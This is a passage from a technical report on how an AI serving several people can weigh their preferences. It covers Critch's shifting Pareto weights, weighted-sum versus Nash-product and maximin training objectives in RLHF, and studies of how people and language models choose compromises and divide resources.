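Slepnev's rule needs a small correction when a flat stretch runs smoothly into a curve instead of ending at a corner. In that case, any weights that make the end of the stretch optimal make every other point on the stretch equally good. Slightly different weights lead to a point just past the end, so the parties can get as close to the end as they like but can't reach it exactly. Slepnev doesn't expect any of this to come up often, because he thinks realistic agents want many things and have curved frontiers, where a single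 set of weights is enough.

People may also like a coin toss less than its expected utilities would imply. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who wants to split a charitable budget between fighting poverty and helping animals. If the benefit from each cause grows linearly with its funding, the Nash product is indifferent between splitting the budget and tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it. They doubt that people drawn to splitting would be just as happy with the coin toss. Alice and Bob could avoid the toss by writing the 76% share into their agreement, but that would settle only the ties they anticipated.

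Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out another reason to worry about ties. The weights may only narrow the choice to a range of tied outcomes, some of which may leave a principal worse off than having no agreement. In the example, compared with bargaining over each decision separately, both people gain only when Alice's share in her situation is between 50% and 76%.

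Critch suggests adjusting the principals' utility functions very slightly, so that the frontier curves and has a single optimal point. This breaks ties, but the weights then have to be extremely precise. If the AI treats linear utilities as x^0.99, for example, a weight of 0.501 on Alice's utility gives her 60 of 100 units, and a weight of 0.51 gives her nearly all of them. A larger adjustment would make the split less sensitive to the weights but would also misrepresent what the principals want.

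### Principals who disagree about the facts

Alice and Bob have so far agreed on how likely each situation is. Critch proved that when they disagree, the AI must shift its weights as it learns, toward whichever principal's beliefs better predicted what it has seen.

Each principal judges a plan by their own probabilities, so a Pareto optimal plan maximizes w1 times the utility that Alice expects by her beliefs plus w2 times the utility that Bob expects by his. Suppose the AI will make an observation o before it acts. Alice's expected utility is a sum over everything the AI might observe, in which each term is the probability she gives to that observation times the utility she would expect after it. Bob's has the same form. What the AI does after seeing o affects only the terms for o, so it should maximize

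w1·P_A(o)·E_A[u1 | o] + w2·P_B(o)·E_B[u2 | o].

Here P_A(o) is the probability Alice assigned to o beforehand, given the AI's actions up to then, and E_A[u1 | o] is her expected utility given o. After the observation, the weights are effectively w1·P_A(o) and w2·P_B(o). If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, the two probabilities are equal and cancel out, which leaves the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

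In the cake bet, Alice gave red a probability of 90% and Bob gave it 10%, so if the cake turns out red, equal weights become 9 to 1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 · 30 = 27, sharing it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets all of it. If the weights are fixed and Alice's is between 1/3 and 2/3, the AI shares the cake whatever its color. At exactly 1/3, sharing the cake and giving it to Bob score the same, so the AI could let the color decide between them, but Alice would still expect no more than 20, compared with 27 from the bet.

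The weights can change quickly. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and the AI makes five observations in a row, each of which Alice had given a probability of 0.8 and Bob 0.4. Each observation doubles the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's, so after five the ratio is 32 to 1 and Bob's weight has fallen to about 0.03.

How much this hurts Bob depends on the frontier. On the menu of A, B and C, one such observation moves the AI from the compromise to Alice's favorite, which leaves Bob with nothing. If they are instead dividing 100 units and both have square-root utilities, Alice gets 80 units after one observation and 99.9 after five.

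Maximizing the Nash product over the whole plan doesn't prevent the drift, because that plan is also Pareto optimal and so must follow the same rule. In the cake example, the bet has a product of 27 · 27 = 729, compared with only 400 for sharing. An AI that struck a new Nash bargain after each observation, giving no credit for earlier predictions, wouldn't drift toward either person, but it would also miss every bet that both wanted to make.

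Critch notes that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. The AI behaves as if either Alice or Bob were right about everything, including values, and it had to find out which. Evidence for Alice's beliefs then counts as evidence for her goals. This is only a way of doing the calculation, since the color of a cake is no evidence that Alice's wishes matter more than Bob's. Critch speculates that a person who combined several outlooks this way might feel as if they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

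### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows the theorem as it moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. The first principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 0.2 probability of failing because of the ice.

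In one run, every move succeeded. The agent started toward goal 2, and the second principal's weight fell with each successful step. Eight successes in a row have a probability of 0.8^8, or about 0.17, under the second principal's beliefs and 1 under the first's, so the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's had grown about sixfold after eight steps. The agent then turned around and went to goal 1.

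In the other run the ice was slippery, and the first move failed. The first principal had given this a probability of zero, so their weight dropped to zero permanently, and the agent went to goal 2. If the first principal had allowed even a 1% chance of slipping, the failure would have cut their relative weight by a factor of 20, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it. A principal in such an arrangement should therefore avoid claiming to be certain of anything.

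Desai and colleagues also examined how each run would look to the losing principal. From each position in the run, they ran 100 simulations in which the world worked as that principal believed. In the first run, the second principal expected a good result until the agent turned, when their expectations fell sharply. In the slippery run, the first principal lost hope after one move. The experiment is an illustration on a toy problem with no human participants, so it doesn't show whether real people would accept this.

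### Why both accept the drift beforehand

Both principals expect the drift to favor them, so neither thinks they are giving anything up by agreeing. Suppose the AI will watch ten times for an event that Alice thinks has a 0.8 probability each time and Bob thinks has a 0.4 probability. Each time the event occurs, the ratio doubles in Alice's favor. Each time it doesn't, which Alice gave a probability of 0.2 and Bob gave 0.6, the ratio triples in Bob's favor. Alice expects eight occurrences, which would leave her ahead by about 28 to 1. Bob expects four, which would leave him ahead by about 46 to 1.

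However, both people prefer the cake bet to sharing only because at least one of them is wrong about the cake's likely color. The bet gives one person the whole cake and the other nothing, so their utilities add up to 30 whatever the color, while sharing would give a total of 40. If red and green are equally likely, each person will get 15 on average from the bet, although each expected 27 and could have had 20 for certain by sharing.

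The case for shifting weights depends on why the designer cares about Pareto optimality. If the project needs the principals' consent, it has to look good by their own expectations, and an AI that settles their bets will attract them more than one that doesn't. Critch and Russell hope this appeal could persuade rival states to share one AI instead of racing to build two. A designer who mainly wants Alice and Bob to end up well has good reason to refuse the bet and share the cake.

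The theorem also assumes that the disagreement will last. Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs, and each has decided not to change their mind. If Bob had seen the bakery's order book, Alice would want to know what was in it, and once he told her, they might agree about the color. If they are equally confident, the bet beats sharing only while each is more than two-thirds sure of their own color. Critch suggests that someone in Bob's position might trade such information for a higher weight, and leaves a procedure for these trades to later work.

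Once the AI has seen the cake, the loser of the bet would rather have shared it and may be tempted to leave the arrangement. Critch and Russell say that bet-settling contracts are beneficial only if the principals are still willing to honor them afterward. The temptation to leave can grow with every observation, since a principal whose weight has fallen to 0.03 has little left to lose. The principals could agree on a minimum weight for each. This would rule out some bets that both of them want, but it would give whoever turns out to be wrong a reason to stay.

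## What happens when language models are trained on sums and on concave objectives

Developers have to train a language model to pursue an objective, because they can't expect it to work out the best plan from a formula. The model writes responses to many prompts, a scoring system rates each response, and the training procedure makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. The rating, or reward, often comes from a second model fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

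Some studies use one reward for each group of people, but most use one for each goal, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A goal has no claim to a fair share, though a person might have one. Studies of goals can therefore show how a training objective behaves, but not whether people would accept the result.

With either kind of reward, developers usually multiply each reward by a fixed weight and add the results. The weights are hard to interpret. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness. A model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 may still not behave as that user intended.

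### The penalty for departing from the starting model

A model that chases reward alone can end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. If the starting model gave a response probability p0 and the model now gives it p, training maximizes the average of

r − β·ln(p/p0),

where r is the weighted sum of the rewards and β sets the strength of the penalty.

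At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another changes nothing, which requires r − β·ln(p/p0) to be the same for every response. So p is proportional to

p0·exp(r/β).

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, use the same formula to describe a single training step.

Suppose a model chooses among A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.55, 0.55), with weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, and starts out equally likely to pick each option. At β = 0.1, the trained model picks A 57% of the time, C 35% and B 8%. At β = 0.02, it picks A 92% of the time.

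The penalty softens the jump between outcomes. Without it, raising Alice's weight from 0.54 to 0.56 switches the choice from C to A. At β = 0.1, the same change raises the probability of A only from 39% to 45%.

But the penalty spreads probability over all the options, whether or not they are compromises. With equal weights, an AI without a penalty would always choose C. At β = 0.1, the trained model picks C only 45% of the time, and A and B 27% of the time each. Alice and Bob each get an expected utility of 0.52, less than the 0.55 they would both get from C. In the division of 100 units, equal weights give every split the same reward, so training doesn't change the model's starting probabilities, even if it began as likely to give Alice everything as to split the units evenly.

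The result also depends on how often the starting model picks each option. Suppose it picks C only 1% of the time and divides the rest equally between A and B. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and β = 0.1, the trained model picks A 87% of the time and C still only 1%.

### What a reward model learns from pooled choices

When the rewards are supposed to represent people, developers often pool everyone's choices between responses and fit one reward model to them. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that this model generally doesn't learn people's average utility. If it did, training on it would be equivalent to maximizing an equal-weight sum of their utilities.

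The usual reward model assumes that a person chooses X over Y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more utility X gives them. Suppose 70% of people prefer X by 1 unit and the other 30% prefer Y by 10 units. Y gives people 2.3 more units on average. But the first group picks X 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so X wins 51% of all comparisons, and the reward model scores X higher. It would still do so if the minority preferred Y by 100 units, because they already choose Y almost every time and a stronger preference would barely change their choices.

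Aouad and colleagues propose fitting the reward model to match as many individual choices as possible. They prove that this recovers the average ranking if people's departures from the average are symmetric. In a test with simulated people, the method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It wouldn't help the 30% here, because their preferences make the distribution lopsided and X still wins most comparisons.

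The formula for choices also compares utilities between people. It assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy at the same difference in utility, so it treats someone who chooses more consistently as caring more. This provides a conversion rate between people's utilities, which their preferences alone can't provide, but someone might choose consistently only because they read carefully.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find that pooling leaves each person exactly as well off, on average, as if the AI answered every query by drawing a labeler at random and following that labeler's choice. This result assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of a response, and that the model chooses between two responses with the probabilities implied by the pooled reward model.

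Asking a random labeler gives everybody some influence but ignores how much a decision matters to them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting total utility can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. If developers instead estimate each person's utilities and maximize a weighted sum, the optimum is again generally an extreme point, which settles each query completely in favor of one response. With many queries, people can still win different ones, as Alice and Bob did with ten goods.

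Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences to the choices of 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model responses, then calculated how each annotator would fare, without training a language model. Under both the weighted sum and pooled RLHF, some annotators did worse than they would have if the AI had picked between responses at random. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum utility can prevent this, but it lowers the average. Most of the decrease came from protecting a small number of annotators.

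They prove that imposing such a floor amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. But the extra weight may not be enough without the floor, because it may only create a tie between options. On the menu, suppose Alice and Bob have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the AI has to guarantee Bob 0.3. The best it can do is choose A with 45% probability and C otherwise. Raising Bob's weight to about 0.49 makes this lottery optimal, but A and C are then equally good, so the AI could still always choose A, which leaves Bob with nothing.

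### Training on a concave objective

A floor changes someone's weight only if they would fall below it, whereas a concave objective adjusts everyone's weight throughout training. Let J1 and J2 be Alice's and Bob's average rewards under the current model, measured from zero. For the weighted Nash product, training maximizes

w1·ln J1 + w2·ln J2.

The implied weights are then w1/J1 and w2/J2. So at each step the developers estimate the averages from a batch of responses, score every response by

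(w1/J1)·r1 + (w2/J2)·r2,

and make the usual adjustment toward higher scores. They then measure the averages again and recalculate the weights. The factor 1/J is the slope of the logarithm. For other members of the α family it becomes 1/J^α, and under maximin all the weight goes to whoever has the lowest average.

On the menu, Alice and Bob both start with an average of about 0.52. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A scores 1.16, C scores 1.06 and B scores 0.77, so the first step favors A. At β = 0.1, the weighted sum ends up with averages of 0.77 for Alice and 0.27 for Bob. If training pushed the averages that far here, A would score 0.78, C would score 1.25 and B would score 1.49, so the next step would take probability away from A.

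The table shows where training ends if it reaches the exact optimum with the penalty included.

| Objective | β | A | B | C | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.1 | 57% | 8% | 35% | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Weighted sum | 0.02 | 92% | under 0.1% | 8% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Nash product | 0.1 | 31% | 14% | 54% | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Nash product | 0.02 | 15% | under 0.1% | 85% | 0.62 | 0.47 |

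Weakening the penalty moves the weighted sum toward Alice's favorite and the Nash product toward the compromise.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that a single reward function, fixed during training, cannot in general have the same effect, though it would be simpler. A fixed reward function can reproduce an objective's ranking of policies only if some weighted sum would rank them the same way. On the menu, for example, no fixed reward can rank a coin toss between A and B above both options, as the Nash product does.

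In a particular case, a fixed reward can still produce the same trained model if it is a weighted sum that uses the final implied weights, because the penalty breaks the ties those weights would otherwise leave. But developers know these weights only after training. They are 0.98 and 0.90 at β = 0.1 and 0.97 and 0.86 at β = 0.02, and they would change again with different options or a different starting model.

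Choosing the zero point is difficult in practice because reward model scores can be negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm. In the experiments in *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained models had average rewards between about −1.2 and 1.9. Developers could instead measure each group's gain over the starting model, which would be a natural disagreement point, but every gain would then be zero when training begins, making the weights infinite. They would have to set the baseline somewhat lower. Even then, if a group's gain is close to zero, small errors in measuring that gain would greatly change the group's weight.

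Developers also have to decide what the averages cover. If J1 is Alice's average over all prompts, the model can side with her on the prompts she cares about and with Bob on the ones he cares about. Separate averages for each prompt would lead to a separate bargain on each, with the waste that Armstrong described. Developers could also take the logarithms of each response's own scores and average the results. This is a fixed reward function, so Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule it out, but it applies the concave function ex post and can make the model refuse lotteries that both people want.

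Researchers began to apply these objectives to groups of people in 2024. Huiying Zhong and colleagues analyzed how to learn each party's reward and then maximize the sum, the Nash product or a maximin-type objective. In MaxMin-RLHF, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues learned separate rewards for groups with different preferences and trained the model for the group it served worst. Both approaches need a reasonably accurate reward for every group, and some later work studies how to get one.

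*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a concave objective to decide whose preferences to ask about. An AI can guess some people's choices better than others', and asking people directly is expensive. The method scores each person by how accurately the training data represent them. It then uses each query where the expected improvement adds most to the sum of a concave function of those scores, so an equal improvement counts for more when a person's score is low. In the paper's most inequality-averse setting, it counts about four times as much for someone at 0.6 as for someone at 0.9.

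In their experiments, true labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between a model trained only on AI guesses and one trained only on true labels. The people were synthetic personas, and the true labels came from existing datasets. The concave function applies only to data accuracy, so a model that predicts Bob's preferences perfectly can still give him nothing if its developers then maximize a sum that favors Alice.

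### When one goal improves and another declines

The clearest evidence of trouble with weighted sums comes from studies that train models on several goals. Lu and Jiang trained small language models on math problems with separate rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They tried ten ways of combining the rewards on three models, including a fixed weighted sum, a smoothed version of maximin, and Nash-MTL, which treats each training step as a Nash bargain among the goals. In 19 of the 30 runs, they found interference, meaning that one goal fell well below its peak while another improved. The goal that fell was always accuracy.

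Some of the decline could have come from the general instability of this kind of training, so one of the models was also trained on accuracy alone. It finished with an accuracy of 0.535, compared with 0.359 when trained on the equal-weight sum of all three goals. The two runs had similar accuracy early in training.

Other tasks gave more extreme results. A model trained on a weighted sum to summarize news articles cut its summaries from 44 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about four. Its score for faithfulness to the article rose, since a four-token summary can contain few mistakes, but its score for covering the content fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

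Lu and Jiang use a covariance to explain whether each small training step raises or lowers a goal's average reward. The reward rises if responses with a higher combined score also tend to do better on that goal, and falls if they tend to do worse. On the menu, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and equal starting probabilities, the covariance between Bob's utility and the weighted sum is about −0.03, so his expected utility falls from the first step. But this rule covers only one step at a time, and it failed to predict the declines in mathematical accuracy and in the coverage of the summaries.

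Concave methods did not reliably prevent interference between goals. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the older models, made by Alibaba, accuracy fell under both smoothed maximin and Nash-MTL while the other goals improved. On a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain sum caused interference. Nash-MTL uses a bargaining rule to choose the direction of each training step, which doesn't guarantee a good compromise at the end of training.

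Interference isn't always a failure. If accuracy falls by 0.14 while conciseness and clarity together gain more than that, an equal-weight sum goes up, which is what the developers asked for. The count of 19 runs doesn't separate such trades from cases where the model could have done better on everything.

Lu and Jiang's remedy raises a goal's weight during training when the covariance between its reward and the training signal drops below a target. At the highest target, final accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 0.358 to 0.435, and accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859, so the method found a different trade-off between the two goals. On the news summaries, coverage still collapsed.

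In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) replaced the sum with the lower of two scores, one for practical help and one for warmth. They argue that a sum lets a model become ever warmer while giving no real help. For each turn of a conversation, they had a model write eight candidate replies and a second model score them on both goals. They then trained the model to prefer the reply whose lower score was highest over the one whose lower score was lowest. Ties went to the reply with the higher total, which for two goals makes the rule the same as leximin.

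In emotional-support conversations, the lower of the help and warmth scores rose on average from 0.37 to 0.64. The help score rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and the warmth score from 0.47 to 0.71. In price negotiations, where the starting model was already fairly balanced, the lower score rose only from 0.583 to 0.657.

The benefit didn't always last through a conversation. Over ten turns of emotional support, the new model stayed ahead of the version it was trained from, which became less warm as conversations went on. But the new model's lead over the original model, which was warm from the start and gradually became more helpful, disappeared by the fifth turn. In negotiations, the lead shrank to almost nothing over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that selecting by the lower score helps in proportion to how unbalanced the starting model is.

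The experiment doesn't show whether using the minimum caused the improvement. Tu and colleagues argue that sums lead to collapse, but they didn't test this by training a model on the same candidates ranked by the sum of their scores. Both scores rose by about 0.2, which a sum would also have rewarded. The model that scored the candidates also judged the results, so some of the improvement may reflect how that model scores replies. The reply with the lowest minimum also isn't necessarily lopsided, since one that scores 0.1 on both goals ranks below one that scores 0.2 and 0.9.

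Tan and colleagues, who train models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, argue that many methods compromise too early. They say training can stall when the goals pull equally hard in opposite directions, even though all of them could end up better if one got worse for a while. Their method allows this temporary loss by mostly ignoring a token's harm to one goal when the token helps the others enough.

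With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, an AI judge gave their model an average score of 7.49 out of 10. Two other methods for training on several goals averaged 7.03 and 6.49. The new model beat both on each goal separately, so the other two methods must have fallen short of the frontier. Scores varied widely between responses, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The averages also depend on the judge's accuracy, and Tan and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to check whether a model strikes the balance its developers asked for.

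This criticism is mainly about how training searches. If a model could adopt any probabilities for its responses, a weighted sum with the usual penalty would have a single peak, so training could not get stuck at a lower one. Real models can get stuck because training adjusts millions or billions of shared parameters in small steps.

The paper's definition of a trap is also too broad. It covers any point where the goals' weighted pulls cancel out but a loss to one goal would let the others gain substantially, and most good compromises fit that description. For example, when Alice and Bob have square-root utilities and equal weights, the even split maximizes the sum, yet Alice could still gain if Bob lost. If each reward represented a person, a method that ignores one person's losses whenever the others gain enough would also need a safeguard for minorities.

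### Different answers for different people

Sometimes nobody needs to compromise, because the AI can give different users different responses. Suppose half of its users get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the other half have the opposite preferences. If the AI chooses between the responses with the same probabilities for everyone, the average utility is 0.5, whatever those probabilities are. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can give every user a utility of 1.

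*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this idea to overlapping groups of people. Finding one lottery that is best for parents and another that is best for people over 60 isn't enough, because some users belong to both groups and get only one answer. Learning a separate lottery for every combination of groups would leave too little data for each. The paper's algorithm keeps a lottery for each group, blends the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to, and adjusts the lotteries after each comparison. With enough data, no single lottery would be much more popular than the AI's answers within any of the groups.

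They turn this into a guarantee about utility by comparing the AI's answers with the best fixed lottery for each group. If people pick their top-rated response over their bottom-rated one 98% of the time, that lottery could give a group at most about 2.07 times the average utility that the AI does. The limit gets closer to 1 when a group's members share a favorite.

One test of the algorithm used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one comparison generated from each person's ratings. For the worst-served of six overlapping groups, the best fixed lottery was 1.08 times as good as the algorithm's choices, 1.12 times as good as picking coffees at random, and 1.28 times as good as a standard method that learns one lottery for everybody. The standard method therefore served the worst-off group worse than random picking did.

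In a second test, a language model played people of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The corresponding figures were 1.07 for the algorithm and 1.36 for a single lottery for everybody. Both tests used lotteries over a few fixed options, and Brodkey and colleagues didn't train a language model.

This approach works for cups of coffee and chat replies, since what one person gets takes nothing from anyone else. When Alice and Bob share a budget or must live under one policy, the AI can't give each of them a separate result, so it needs an aggregator again.

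Training a separate model for every user would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues look for a small set that serves everybody almost as well. Each reward represents a goal, and each user's preferences are weights on those goals. The method trains a model for one set of weights, finds the other weights for which that model is already nearly optimal, and trains another model only for weights not yet covered. In four experiments, sets of three to six models covered the possible weights well. For a task with four goals, a full grid of weights would have required 14,911 models, but the method trained 11 or 12 and kept five.

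A model's behavior doesn't change evenly as the weights on its goals change. Kim and colleagues asked models whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. A model with equal weights on two goals gave almost the same answer as one with all the weight on a single goal. A model with weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 gave an answer that differed from the answers at both extremes.

A portfolio can cover every set of weights without containing a compromise, because Kim and colleagues measure coverage by the weighted sum. In the division, a portfolio covers every pair of weights perfectly if one model gives Alice all 100 units and another gives Bob all of them. On the menu, if one model chooses A and another chooses B, the better of the two is always within 0.05 of the best weighted sum, so a portfolio with that tolerance could leave out C. Developers who need one model that everybody can accept would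 have to add that condition, for example by requiring that at least one model give each person some minimum utility.

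## Which compromises people and language models choose

Whether everybody can accept a compromise is partly a question about people, so experiments can help answer it. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to judge cases where the sum and the Nash product recommend different options. Each case has three equally large groups and three proposals from a local health department. In one of them, the proposals cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

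| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest sum, and proposal three has the highest product. Participants had to say which proposal was the "best compromise". In other versions, the numbers stood for fewer days of waiting, fewer minutes of travel or extra years of life.

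The participants were U.S. adults who worked on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Only 646 of 3,239 people passed a test on reading charts, so the sample favors people who are careful with numbers. The survey had four versions, each with 102 participants. One used only text, one added a bar chart in which a proposal's total area matched its sum, one added a three-dimensional chart that drew each proposal as a box whose volume equaled its product, and one included both charts.

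| What participants saw | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the remaining option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% |

Support for the product was highest among people who saw the chart of the sum, so the charts didn't simply push people toward the rule they illustrated. The text-only result is weaker evidence because many people probably struggled with the bare numbers. When both rules recommended the same option, only 42% of text-only answers picked it, compared with 64–76% of answers with charts and the 33% expected from guessing.

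### The product or plain equality

These cases used only the outcomes 1, 51 and 101. With those numbers and equal groups, the two rules can rank a pair of options in opposite orders only when one option gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, and the other gives every group 51. The first has the higher sum and the second has the higher product. The second is also the equal option and the best one for the worst-off group. Leximin, the version of maximin that breaks ties, ranks every possible combination of these outcomes exactly as the Nash product does. The main result therefore shows that most people reject an option that leaves one group with almost nothing, but it can't show that they reject it because its product is lower.

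Moore and colleagues compared the product with other rules, including a sum with a penalty for differences between the groups. When the penalty had a weight of 0.2 or 0.3, this rule made the same choices as the product in every case, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. At other weights, participants preferred the product's choices.

They also report a strong preference for the product over maximin. This finding relies mainly on a second set of cases, because in the first set maximin could differ from the product only through ties. Outcomes in the second set range from 1 to 101, which is wide enough for the two to favor different options. For example, among (101, 101, 2), (90, 50, 20) and (25, 25, 25), the first has the largest sum, the second has the largest product, and the third has the largest minimum, so maximin selects it. Participants again favored the product over the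 sum in the second set.

How often the choice of rule matters depends on the data. The sum and the product disagreed in 0.8% of all possible cases in the first set and 17% in the second. Moore and colleagues also converted three existing datasets into utilities. The rules disagreed in 15% of cases in one, a collection of values for and against everyday actions, and in about 1% of cases in the other two. The researchers describe these figures as rough.

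The wording of the task may have favored the product. Both people and language models were asked for a compromise, and the models were also told that several parties might have to accept slightly worse outcomes to balance everyone's wishes. People might answer differently if asked for the best policy. The participants also had nothing at stake and belonged to none of the groups, and some cases were far-fetched, such as a proposal that adds 101 years to people's lives.

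The experiment measures which answers American outsiders find acceptable when judging a single decision with known outcomes. It doesn't show that the Nash product is the right rule. The participants also never judged a series of decisions, where Armstrong's objection to separate compromises applies.

### The same test on early language models

Moore and colleagues gave the cases to five language models that are now several generations old, replacing the charts with written calculations. When given no calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the option with the highest product in 88% of the cases where the rules disagreed, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 93%. Neither ever chose the option with the highest sum. An older model, davinci-002, did no better than chance.

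That looks like a stronger version of the human preference, but when both rules recommended the same option, GPT-4 chose it only 40% of the time and Claude 3 Opus only 45%. GPT-4 could find the largest sum or product when the researchers asked for it, so it wasn't choosing compromises by calculating either one.

A bias toward equal numbers might explain both results. A model with that bias would choose 51 for everybody over (101, 101, 1), as it would if it maximized the product. But it would also choose 51 for everybody over (101, 51, 51), even though the latter is better for one group and worse for none. Moore and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

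### Models that divide resources themselves

Later work suggests that a model's apparent values depend on whether it picks from a list or has to work out a division itself. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models problems that people had answered in a 2007 experiment. In one problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money, and value the goods as follows:

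| Person | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets good 1, the second gets good 2 and the money, and the third gets good 3, everybody has 45. This division has the highest Nash product and the highest minimum. Its total is 135, slightly below the maximum of 140. The division that reaches 140 leaves the first person without any goods. In the 2007 experiment, 55% of people proposed the equal division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did.

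People favored equality more strongly than maximizing the Nash product does. In all but one of the problems, the most equal division wasn't Pareto optimal, but many people chose it anyway. In one such problem, a third of the human answers gave everyone exactly the same utility, but only one of 400 model answers did.

When Hosseini and Khanna turned five problems into multiple-choice questions, two of the models switched to choosing the equal division most of the time. GPT-4o picked it more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it more than 70% of the time in four of the five. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 still almost never picked it. The cases in *Intuitions of Compromise* were also multiple-choice, which may be why GPT-4 chose compromises so often there.

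The models' explanations help account for the difference. The models often handed out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which tends to produce a high total but rarely an equal division. They also made mistakes in comparing values. A model's division may therefore reflect its method more than what it would consider fair, and models that reason better could divide the goods differently.

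In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 newer models on a longer task. Each model assigned questions one by one to 12 recipients, which were themselves smaller language models of differing ability. The researchers treated each assignment as a job that benefits its recipient. They measured fairness by how evenly the jobs were spread, where 1 is perfectly even, and efficiency by correct answers relative to cost. The table compares three of the models with simple rules.

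| Who assigns the jobs | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest jobs | 0.959 | 38.9 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.637 | 47.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.525 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.415 | 44.3 |
| Rule: one of the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation. The models distributed jobs unevenly, but this improved efficiency little. GPT-5 was only 14% more efficient than the rule that kept jobs almost equal. No model reached 60% of the efficiency of the rule that favored the best performers, so an allocator that maximized the total would have done much better. The models received details of only the three most recent rounds, which may have made it hard to identify the best performers.

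The leaderboard ranks models by fairness multiplied by efficiency. This score resembles the Nash product, but it multiplies two properties of the whole group instead of the recipients' utilities. Shi and colleagues also found that threats and temptations in the prompt could make a model's allocation more equal, and that limiting the length of its answers made the allocation less equal. Because a model's preference shifts so easily, it is a poor substitute for an explicit objective.

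Two studies from 2026 extend this work. *Fair Like Us?* puts models in the first-person role rather than that of an outside planner, and compares them with people on identical problems. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* tests whether models show the same disagreement and indecision about medical decisions as people do. It notes that earlier studies of kidney allocation found people's answers diverse and unstable. If that is right, there may be no single human standard for a model to match.

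### One agent for everybody or one for each

An office assistant has to infer how much each request matters from people's messages, rather than from a table of utilities. *Worse Together* compared single agents with teams of agents at this in four simulated workplaces. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, with teams in which each agent served one user and could message the others.

| What users share | Measure of success | What the single agent was to prioritize | Single agent | Team |
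|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best plan | "Do your best for everyone" | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a release | Value of code added, relative to the best plan | The most valuable set of changes | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | Clinical need | 83–85% | 70–71% |
| Group meal or trip | One particular user's request honored | No instruction | 88% | 44% |

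The single agent never received numerical weights. In the first two workplaces, Paliskara and colleagues scored the results with a weighted sum that the agents couldn't see, so the single agent had to work out the priorities from users' remarks. For example, one user wrote that her results would go to an executive review on Monday, and another wrote that Friday would be fine. When the researchers tried 1,000 random sets of weights that kept the same order of priority, the single agent still beat the team in nearly the same number of scenarios.

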